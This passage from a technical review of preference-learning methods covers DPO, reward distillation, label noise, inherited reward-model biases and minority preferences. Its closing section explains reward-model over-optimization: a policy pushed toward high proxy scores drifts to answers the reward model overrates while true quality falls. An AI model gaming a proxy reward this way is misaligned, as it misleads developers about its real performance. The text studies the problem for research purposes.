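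Developers also have to match $\beta$ to the scale of the scores. For the dog pair, the target multiplies the reference policy's odds by 20 when $\beta=0.5$, but by about 3.3 million when $\beta=0.1$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a $\beta$ that suits one reward model may be far too low for another. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 100 and picked the one that performed best on validation data.

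The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA used three rounds of margin matching to produce the final version of a very large model. According to the report, DPO ignores how much better the preferred response is, so it overfits and needlessly unlearns good responses that narrowly lost. However, most of the training pairs were synthetic, and the reward model that supplied the margins had also decided which response won, so its errors affected both the labels and the targets. The Nemotron model shows that margin matching works at scale, but it is not evidence that the method protects against corrupted labels.

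### What the equivalence theorem assumes

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy that minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the KL-regularized objective for the same reward. Under the theorem's assumptions, ordinary training on stored pairs would give the same result as reinforcement learning. The proof starts from the fact behind DPO, that the best policy's implicit margins equal the reward's margins on every pair, so its distillation loss is zero. Any policy with zero loss must have the same ratios between response probabilities as the best policy. Since the probabilities add up to one, the two policies must be the same.

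That last step works only if the training pairs include every possible pair of responses to every prompt. The theorem also assumes that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, that the reward model always gives a response the same finite score, and that the policy can represent any distribution over responses.

The theorem holds even if the reward is wrong, and it does not require a Bradley-Terry reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, perfect distillation produces the policy that is optimal under those inflated scores.

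Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt. Suppose one prompt has four responses, which form the pairs A–B and C–D. A loss of zero fixes the odds of A against B and of C against D, but not the odds of A against C. The policy could make both A and B a thousand times less likely without changing the loss, and the lost probability could go to text that nobody has scored. Adding the pair B–C would fix the odds among all four responses, but their total probability could still fall without changing the loss.

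Distillation keeps margins finite but does not by itself stop the policy from shifting probability away from the responses in the data. Fisch and colleagues observed this in their training runs. Adding a penalty for diverging from the reference policy reduced the loss of probability on both preferred and rejected responses.

Another remedy is to collect scores for responses that the policy is likely to produce. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes a method called REBEL, which applies the same squared loss online, to responses that the policy generates during training. This makes the coverage assumption less unrealistic, but the reward model then has to score text unlike anything in its own training data.

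### Two different anchors

Researchers, including Fisch and colleagues, use the word "anchor" for both the reference policy and the target reward model. The loss measures implicit margins relative to the reference policy, while the reward model determines the margin at which training should stop.

With $\beta=0.5$, a target margin of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the gift ideas by about 20. The policy's final odds are then 5 to 1 if the reference policy's odds are 1 to 4, and 20 to 1 if they are even. Changing the reference policy changes the final odds but not the target margin.

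The distinction matters because only the reward model can supply evidence against a flipped label.

### Labels and scores in one loss

Developers may not want to discard the labels entirely, since the reward model also makes mistakes. A simple compromise is to add the two losses. The following calculation is an illustration, not an experimental result, and it assumes the policy learns the dog pair separately from all others.

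Let $v$ be the policy's margin in favor of the gift ideas. The flipped label favors the other response, so with equal weights the combined loss is

$$-\log\sigma(-v)\;+\;(v-1.5)^2$$

The slope of the combined loss with respect to the margin $v$ is $\sigma(v)+2(v-1.5)$, which is zero at about $v=1.12$. DPO alone would push the margin in the wrong direction without limit, and distillation alone would bring it to 1.5. The flipped label therefore reduces the margin by 0.38 but does not reverse the order of the two responses.

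The flipped label does so little damage because the DPO term's slope is never steeper than 1, while the squared term's slope grows with the distance from the target. With equal weights, a label cannot move the margin by more than 0.5. A flip reverses a pair's order only when the reward model's margin is below 0.25, and reversing such close pairs does little harm.

The same limit applies to correct labels. If the label is correct but the reward model favors the worse response by 1.5, the policy settles at a margin of 1.12 in favor of the worse response. The term "equal weights" is therefore rather misleading, since the reward model determines which response the policy favors in nearly every serious disagreement. The table shows the final margin in favor of the better response for different weights on the distillation loss, with the DPO weight fixed at 1.

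| Loss | Label wrong, reward model right | Both right | Label right, reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | no limit, wrong direction | no limit, right direction | no limit, right direction |
| DPO plus 0.1 × distillation | −0.45 | 2.06 | 0.45 |
| DPO plus distillation | 1.12 | 1.59 | −1.12 |
| Distillation alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

Any choice of weight assumes something about which source is more reliable. Weighting the two losses equally relies on the reward model far more than the earlier soft label did. The soft label allowed for 20% random flips and gave the dog pair a margin of only 0.11. Developers who know roughly how noisy their labels are would do better to choose the weight accordingly, or to use the soft label.

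### Pessimism about the reward model

A single target can be wrong, and distillation reproduces its errors faithfully. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version that uses a set of plausible reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The policy should do well even under the least favorable of them:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\min_{i}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i]\Big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

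Subtracting the reference policy's average score prevents a reward model from looking unfavorable merely because it gives low scores to everything.

A second theorem describes the solution. Each reward model has its own best policy, and the pessimistic choice is the one closest to the reference policy, as measured by the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi]$. This divergence is especially large when a policy gives almost no probability to responses that the reference policy would produce. The proof shows that the most a policy can gain under a reward model is $\beta$ times the divergence for that model's best policy. The reward model whose best policy is closest to the reference policy therefore offers the smallest gain, so the pessimistic method optimizes for that model.

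Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy produces each half the time, and $\beta=1$. One reward model scores the first response 0.5 higher than the second, and another scores it 2 higher. The optimal policies for these two reward models produce the first response 62% and 88% of the time, respectively, and the pessimistic choice is 62%.

The theorem can give the wrong policy when reward models disagree about which response is better. If the two margins were 2 and −1, any move away from 50% would lower the score under one of the reward models, so the pessimistic policy should stay at 50%. The theorem as stated would instead select the best policy for the margin of −1, which writes the first response 27% of the time. The proof exchanges the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if the set also contains all weighted averages of its reward models but can fail for a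 short list like this one.

In practice, Fisch and colleagues train with an approximation:

$$\min_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i)\;+\;\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

For each batch, the policy trains towards whichever reward model it already matches best, while the second term pulls it back towards the reference policy. Even with one reward model, this term makes training pessimistic, because it is equivalent to considering all reward models whose margins are close to the target's.

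Choosing the reward models is difficult because a small set may not include a good one, while a very varied set keeps the policy close to its starting point, since at least one model will score any change poorly. The method also cannot correct an error that all the reward models share.

### Experiments with a length preference

Fisch and colleagues tested these ideas on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They first trained a reward model on the dataset's human preferences, then used this model as the oracle, relabeling every pair with the preference it treated as correct. When two summaries differed in length by at least 10%, the oracle preferred the longer one 61% of the time.

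The researchers drew training sets of 30,000 pairs each from the relabeled data. The share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred varied across the sets from 20% to 80%, in steps of ten points. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. Each policy was trained on human-written summaries before its preference training, and the oracle scored its summaries of new posts after both stages.

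The comparison included ordinary DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative that aims for the same finite margin on every pair. Four further variants used distillation, pessimism or both:

| Variant | Target | Pessimistic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled DPO | one reward model, trained on the same 30,000 pairs | no |
| Pessimistic DPO | the labels | yes |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO | one reward model, trained on the same 30,000 pairs | yes |
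| Ensemble DPO | five reward models, trained on subsets of those pairs | yes |

The five subsets for the ensemble differed in how often the longer summary was preferred, from 20% to 80%, so the reward models should have differed in how much they rewarded length.

All methods improved on the starting policy at every level of length preference. Improvement was harder when shorter summaries usually won, because the oracle favored longer ones. When the longer summary won at most half the time, all three distillation variants beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally the best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best, well ahead of DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO, which kept the labels as its target, had no advantage over the distillation variants, so most of the improvement probably came from distillation rather than the penalty.

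To find out why the ensemble helped, the researchers tracked which of the five reward models the policy matched best on each training example. When the training data favored short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models from subsets that favored long ones, and vice versa.

The ensemble thus shifted away from the training data's length preference whether the data favored short or long summaries, although the oracle always preferred long ones. This would explain why the ensemble did best when the data favored short summaries but did worse than a single reward model when the data favored long ones. Shifting away from the data's preference helps only when that preference is wrong, and the method cannot detect whether it is.

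Building such an ensemble also requires developers to know which feature to vary, and here they knew it was length. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training run brought no improvement.

The bias in this experiment came from which pairs the researchers selected, not from flipped labels. The oracle that labeled every pair was also the judge, so every label was correct by the standard of the test. A policy trained on such data may learn a misleading rule about length, but it never has to overcome a wrong label, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of corrupted labels.

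All of the reward models learned from the same biased pairs as the policy, or from subsets of them, and shared its base model, so none of them were external. They belong in the first row of the earlier table of arrangements. The study therefore supports explicit reward models, and varied ones in some conditions, much more than it supports external ones. It seems reasonable to expect a reward model trained on cleaner data to be a better target, but these experiments did not test that.

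On data without an artificial length preference, the benefits were small. The researchers trained policies on Anthropic's Helpfulness data and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare their answers with those of the starting model. Ensemble DPO won 65.8% of the comparisons, distilled DPO 65.6% and ordinary DPO 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble beat ordinary DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, with the rest ties. Distilled DPO, which replaces the labels with one reward model's margins, did no better than ordinary DPO, and each won 48.2%.

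### Learning from scores and labels together

In direct reward distillation and policy optimization (DRDO), Nath and colleagues first train a reward model on the preference data. They then train the policy both to reproduce the margins between the reward model's scores and to favor the responses that the labels mark as better.

Unlike the mixed loss for the dog pair, DRDO does not use the implicit reward and has no reference policy. Its policy predicts scores through an extra output layer, which developers remove after training, and only those predictions have to match the oracle's margins. The label term acts on the policy's probability of writing each response. The oracle's scores can therefore affect what the policy writes only through the layers that both outputs share.

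In the mixed loss, the reward model and a flipped label both affect the same quantity, so the reward model can counteract the label. DRDO trains separate outputs on the oracle's scores and the preference labels, so the policy could reproduce the scores perfectly and still learn to write the worse response. Only experiments can show whether the layers these outputs share prevent this.

The label term has a multiplier that makes it stronger when the policy disagrees with the label:

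$$(1-p_w)^{\gamma},\qquad p_w=\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The multiplier is meant to keep the policy learning from close pairs, and Nath and colleagues found that $\gamma=2$ worked best. But it also gives flipped labels a lot of weight. If the policy is already about seven times ($e^2$) as likely to write the better response as the worse one, the multiplier is 0.014 for a correct label and 0.78 for a flipped one, about 55 times as large. At a margin of 2, DPO's weights differ only by a factor of about seven. In the simplified gradient that the paper uses to explain the method, this multiplier sets the strength of the update, so flipped labels could damage DRDO more than DPO.

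The noise tests do not establish whether this method protects against corrupted labels, because they contain no artificially flipped labels. The researchers divided TL;DR by annotator confidence, on a scale from 1 to 9, and by how much the wording of the two summaries differed. One subset had high confidence and large differences, and the other had low confidence and small differences. The paper's appendix distinguishes such uncertain preferences from flipped labels.

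They trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on each subset and tested it on 1,000 news articles, a different kind of text from the Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries, with a human-written one for reference.

| Training data | Average confidence | DRDO wins against DPO | DRDO wins against ensemble DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 44,709 pairs | 5.0 | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| 10,136 clear pairs | 7.3 | 79.1% | 80.9% |
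| 10,000 uncertain pairs | 2.7 | 79.8% | 79.0% |

DRDO won by a wide margin in every comparison, but its advantage was almost the same on clear and uncertain pairs. If the advantage came from better handling of uncertain labels, it should have been larger on the uncertain pairs. The results are more consistent with a general improvement that has little to do with label quality.

The size of DRDO's improvement is hard to judge. DRDO wins about four in five direct comparisons, but its lead was surprisingly small when GPT-4o compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. The human summaries won 52.8% of the time against DRDO, 54.4% against ensemble DPO and 58.5% against DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, DRDO won about 62% of the comparisons with each rival.

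The ensemble in these experiments was also a weak version of the original, because its three reward models differed only in the random starting values of their output layers. Fisch and colleagues deliberately gave their five reward models different exposure to length, and that variety probably made the ensemble useful.

Nath and colleagues also removed each part of DRDO in turn and compared the results on 40 prompts. The full method won 85% of comparisons with a version that lacked the oracle's scores, which suggests that the scores help. It won 90% of comparisons with a version that lacked the label term. That version could be expected to do poorly however good the oracle's scores were, because nothing else in the loss directly trains the policy's writing. The 90% result is therefore weak evidence that labels contain information the scores lack.

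The oracle was trained on the same preference data as the policy, so DRDO as tested does not use an external reward model either. Developers could replace the oracle with an external reward model, because the method needs only the oracle's scores, but the label term would still train the policy on every flipped pair.

### Anchored DPO

Anchored direct preference optimization ties a policy to a reference policy, not to a reward model. In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) trained small networks to choose the best of four items under 12 kinds of artificial noise. The networks had between 8,000 and 260,000 parameters and processed no language. Guessing would give the best item a probability of 0.25. With 20% of the preferences flipped, the unanchored baseline gave it 0.56 when trained on yes-or-no labels, and the anchored version gave it 0.70.

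The baseline, which Wang calls standard DPO, has no reference policy. Adding a reference policy, with yes-or-no labels, gives the DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, so this part of the experiment mainly shows that DPO resists noise better with its reference policy than without it.

The reference policy had also trained for 30 steps on clean data, which gave the anchored version some information from outside the noisy labels. Wang acknowledges that this may be an unfair advantage and reports that gains of 8 to 15% remained with a random reference policy. Wang says the method still needs testing on language models with human feedback.

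## Biases inherited from the reward model

The policy learns some of the reward model's errors, whether developers use the reward model to filter labels or to supply training targets. The damage depends more on whether the reward model's errors follow a pattern than on how often they occur.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a reward model's margins are correct on average for some class of pairs, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A policy that generalizes across 400 such pairs learns roughly the average margin, which is typically off by 0.1. If the reward model also adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response, the average is off by about 0.5, and training on more pairs will not reduce that error. Random error makes training less efficient, but the policy learns the bias toward length as if it were a human preference.

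Some of the clearest experiments on this difference use automatic checkers, which mark single answers right or wrong instead of comparing two responses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with a checker that makes random errors. The outcome depends on

$$J=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right answer})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong answer})$$

The policy improves when $J$ is positive, but more slowly when $J$ is smaller. It learns nothing when $J$ is zero and gets worse when $J$ is negative. If the checker errs at the same rate $\varepsilon$ on right and wrong answers, then $J=1-2\varepsilon$. Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ shrink a recorded preference by the same factor.

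*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy near its reference. Tolerance for random errors varies between models. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

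In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into a checker for decimal sums. When it accepted any answer close enough to the true sum, the trained models' accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the true sum, it made fewer errors, but the models did worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected everything written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved, though later than usual.

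Developers who know that a reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly therefore still know little about what a policy will learn from the other 15%. These results come from arithmetic tasks in which the policies generated their own answers, so the policies could drift towards whatever the checker wrongly accepted. A policy that trains on a fixed set of filtered labels has less opportunity to drift this way. But the contrast was similar with plain DPO, where length-dependent flips did far more damage than random flips at the same rate.

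### Values that come with the base model

A reward model inherits tendencies from its base model before it sees any preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined ten high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. The researchers posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This shows which short answers score highest and lowest without relying on answers written by a language model.

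The researchers then checked how the models ranked two groups of words from a psychological word list. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Across 27 wordings of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the researchers used 27 other wordings to ask for the worst thing ever, so it reflects more than a general tendency to rank certain words higher.

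The differences were moderate. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. Results for other moral categories were less clear. The Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama-based models did, both as answers to what the best thing is and as answers to what the worst thing is, so this difference is hard to interpret as a value.

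The same split appears in the language models underneath. To compare them, the researchers used a score resembling DPO's implicit reward, with Gemma in the place of the reference policy and Llama in the place of the trained policy. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the score is

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The factor $\tfrac12(p+q)$ keeps tokens that are very unlikely under both models from dominating the comparison. For example, a token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of only about 0.000003. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

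The ten reward models also differed in their training data, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained new reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical preference pairs and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. The researchers also trained on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. The two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and the source of the pairs made little difference.

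Even 100,000 pairs may not be enough for other models. A Qwen-based reward model still differed from the Llama-based and Gemma-based ones after training on that many. Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its biases too. Developers who want an external reward model because they doubt their labels would also find it hard to supply 100,000 trusted pairs.

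The study compares reward models with one another, not with people, so it does not show which of them is biased. It also relies on very short answers, and a reward model that favors the word "freedom" might have only a small effect on a policy's full-length advice.

### Two reward models on one base

Two reward models built on Llama are not independent, even if different companies trained them on different data. If both score ambitious advice above family-minded advice, their agreement may only reflect what Llama learned in pretraining. Seven of the eight reward models used to create HH-Clean were built on Llama or Mistral, so their unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent models would have been.

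*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between the errors of two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. By the formula Kohli uses, two judges with a correlation of 0.375 count as 1.45 independent votes, and two with a correlation of 0.24 count as 1.61. This suggests that using a different base helps only a little, but the figures cover errors of all kinds, and the benefit could be larger for a value that one base favors and another does not.

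An inherited bias can do more direct harm if the reward model shares its base with the policy. Suppose people like ambitious and family-minded advice equally, but a Llama-based reference policy gives ambitious advice twice as often. If a reward model on the same base scores ambitious advice 0.35 higher and $\beta=0.5$, training under the KL-regularized objective raises the odds of ambitious advice from 2:1 to about 4:1. The KL penalty does not protect against this bias, because the reference policy has it too.

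### Correcting one bias at a time

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can create another problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each response token. At the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

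Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and response length would have judged the training successful. The policies trained without the penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the damage. The lower accuracy may not come from overconfidence, since shorter answers may also leave out useful reasoning.

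A simplified version of the paper's linear model shows how the correction can raise confidence. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.6 for each unit of length and 0.4 for each unit of confidence. In the reference policy's answers, both features follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.5, because hedging takes words. With $\beta=1$, training changes the average confidence by

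$$1\times0.4+(-0.5)\times0.6=0.1$$

If the developers remove the reward for length, the second term disappears and confidence rises by 0.4, four times as much as before. The reward for confidence has not increased, but the reward model's bias towards length had been offsetting most of its effect.

A test on a fixed set of responses would miss this, because it would show only that the weight on length had fallen to zero and the weight on confidence had not changed. This favorable result would be correct for a different reference policy, in which length and confidence are unrelated, because confidence would rise by 0.4 with or without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result by constructing four reference policies. One correction gives identical results on the fixed responses for all four, even if the testers know the true quality of each response, but the trained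 policies range from a clean improvement to a loss of true quality.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the trained policy's true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias, and the remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality at all. They recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two different reference policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These checks can rule out new biases only in the features that developers measure.

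In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to find biases that nobody has listed in advance. They train a language model to suggest what a reward model is rewarding, then rewrite responses to add or remove that behavior and check whether the scores move as predicted. For FsfairX, the reward model from the audit of public datasets, 48% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both checks, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. They then retrain the reward model on pairs in which the worse response shows the unwanted behavior. They test the retrained model on fixed benchmarks, which cannot show whether a policy trained with it would develop a different bias.

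### Traits that the reward model does not favor

A reward model can also strengthen a trait that it does not favor. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested four reward models independent of the policy. On pairs of similar responses, all four preferred the response without a certain trait. But the policy's better responses tended to have the trait, and selecting the highest-scoring responses made it more common.

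This can happen because a reward model gives the whole response a single score. If one response is 1 point better than another in quality but loses 0.2 for an unwanted trait, it still wins by 0.8, and the trait is selected along with it. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces a link between quality and an unwanted trait. If it does, testing the reward model on matched pairs will not reveal the problem. Developers would also have to compare how common the trait is before and after selection.

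### When the minority is sincere

Sometimes a label contradicts the reward model because the annotator sincerely disagrees with most people. Suppose a user with aging parents nearby asks whether to accept a promotion in another city. One response encourages the user to take the job, and the other suggests staying close to family. Of 1,000 annotators, 700 prefer the first response and 300 prefer the second, and none has made a mistake. An external reward model scores the first response 1.6 higher.

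| Treatment of the 300 contradicted labels | Training weight in favor of taking the job | Policy's margin for taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 70% | 0.85 |
| Drop | 100% | no limit |
| Reverse | 100% | no limit |
| Soft labels for all pairs, assuming 20% random flips | 83% | 1.6 |

Dropping or reversing the labels erases the minority's preference. Soft labels, which seem more careful, depend on an assumption that developers cannot test with these data. If 83% of people preferred the first response and 20% of the labels had flipped at random, about 70% of the labels would favor it, as they do here. The reward model's margin of 1.6 also corresponds to a preference of 83%. The margin and the labels would therefore both be consistent with 20% of the labels having flipped, and developers would conclude that the dataset was noisy even though every label was sincere.

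Plain DPO also serves the minority poorly. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 0.85 multiplies the reference policy's odds of recommending the job by almost 4,800, so the trained policy would hardly ever suggest staying. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises this objection to pooled preferences in general. If 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want caveats, training favors directness for everyone. But the uncorrected dataset at least records the disagreement, which developers could use to train a policy that adapts to different users. Dropping or reversing labels removes that information.

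*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real annotators. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which people in many countries rated conversations with language models, often on controversial topics. A general reward model from OpenAssistant agreed with 64% of the test labels from South Africa but only 52% of those from Mexico. A filter that dropped every pair where the reward model disagreed with the label would discard nearly half of the Mexican labels.

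Oh and colleagues did roughly the opposite. To train a reward model for each of seven countries, they selected the pairs whose labels the general model contradicted or supported only weakly, and gave less weight to those it contradicted most strongly. The resulting models averaged 63.7% accuracy on their own country's labels, compared with 60.3% for models trained on random selections of the same size. This suggests that the contradicted labels were not mostly mistakes.

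The evidence is mixed, though. Training only on contradicted pairs, all weighted equally, reduced average accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing. With Tülu 3, a newer and larger reward model, training on selected pairs was no better than training on all of them. The pairs a noise filter would drop seem to contain real preferences, but probably many errors too.

The weights also make a sincere view count for less the more it contradicts the general reward model. In their simplest form, they give a contradiction of 1.6 a weight of 0.20 and a contradiction of 4 a weight of 0.02. Oh and colleagues reason that a stronger contradiction is more likely to be an annotation error, which may be true on average.

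### Safeguards for minority preferences

Developers could change a label only when several different reward models contradict it. In the promotion example, this would help if a Gemma-based model scored the family-minded response higher, but not if all the reward models reflected the majority's view.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions implied by seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 US demographic groups and found signs that the models share preferences. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed strongly in how they ranked income groups (0.91) but much less in how they ranked ethnic groups (0.30). Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

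Dropping every pair on which the reward models disagree would be no safer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that such a filter can remove cases in which only one judge correctly notices a safety problem. In the example, the filter could remove the pair because one reward model recognized the minority's view.

People could instead review the labels that the reward model contradicts. If each reviewer has a 70% chance of preferring the job advice, a panel of three will vote against a sincere minority label 78% of the time, and a panel of eleven will do so 92% of the time. Adding reviewers gives a better estimate of what the majority thinks but doesn't protect the minority. Votes from a small panel are also hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that with three annotators, a two-to-one split could mean a real difference in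 standards or one person misreading the post.

Showing the pair to the original annotator again would be better. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest this consistency test, although it misses misunderstandings that the annotator repeats. No review of disagreements will catch cases where the label and the reward model share a bias.

Audits by group can show whose labels the reward model contradicts most often. They require each annotator's own labels and some information about the annotators, which many datasets do not include. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites HelpSteer2, which initially included only the average of five annotators' ratings. The individual ratings were added later. The choice of groups also matters. Oh and colleagues caution that treating a country as one group can hide minorities within it.

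If an audit finds that a reward model agrees with one group less often, the group may have different preferences or its labels may contain more errors. The gap may also be hard to close. Elle tried describing the relevant group in the prompt, but most reward models matched the group's opinions better without the description. A cautious developer could limit automatic reversals to questions with checkable answers, where a minority label is more likely to be a mistake, and keep the original labels on questions about values.

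## Over-optimization of a fixed reward model

The fourth premise of the argument for external reward models is that the policy does not exploit the reward model's flaws. Keeping the suspect labels out of the reward model's training does not guarantee this, because even a reward model trained on perfectly clean labels makes mistakes, and a policy trained for high scores tends to exploit them.

### How it differs from inherited bias

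Over-optimization means raising a reward model's score past the point at which true quality stops improving. It grows with optimization pressure, which is how hard the developers' procedure searches for high scores. A reward model that is helpful under light pressure can become harmful as the pressure increases. An inherited bias, by contrast, is present from the start. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers does so on the first batch it scores.

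For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and had a small reward model pick the best of its answers. The reward model picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers, but a description of a tornado out of 100. Its score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from a much larger model, which stood in for human judgment, fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The larger model also made a mistake, rating an answer about potholes above the sponge.

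### The rise and fall of true reward

To measure the effect, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs, it marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized against each one in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

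They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence follows from the number of samples:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the average gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

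Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they wear off, and both coefficients differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is not the penalty strength in DPO. The researchers chose the first curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

The true reward peaks where its slope with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d^*=\alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at $2d^*$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the peak is at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ with a height of $\beta d^*$.

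Suppose that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. These values are illustrative, not fitted.

| Samples | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. Going from 147 samples to 60,000 takes about 400 times as much computation and loses a third of the gain, although the reward model's own score keeps rising.

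Larger reward models and more training data both raised the peak. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, so the larger policy did not over-optimize any faster. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ sampling did for a similar improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

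Every label in this experiment was correct by the gold model's standard, so the decline can happen even when the trusted labels are ideal. Real labels may also depart from what people want, a source of error that the experiment leaves out.

### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the scores are not enough to explain the decline. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_q$ and $V_e$, then each extra point of score brings on average

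$$\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e}$$

points of quality. With equal variances, half of every point is real. The score exaggerates the improvement, but more optimization never does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore attribute the fall mainly to the policy's drift towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that quality depends only on length, and an answer of $\ell$ hundred words has quality $4\ell-\ell^2$, which peaks at 200 words. The reward model fits a straight line to answers of 50 to 150 words. Longer answers are always better in that range, so the reward model ranks every pair correctly and passes any test on held-out pairs from the same range. Above 200 words, longer answers are worse, so it ranks every pair wrongly. Training the policy for high scores lengthens its answers into this range.

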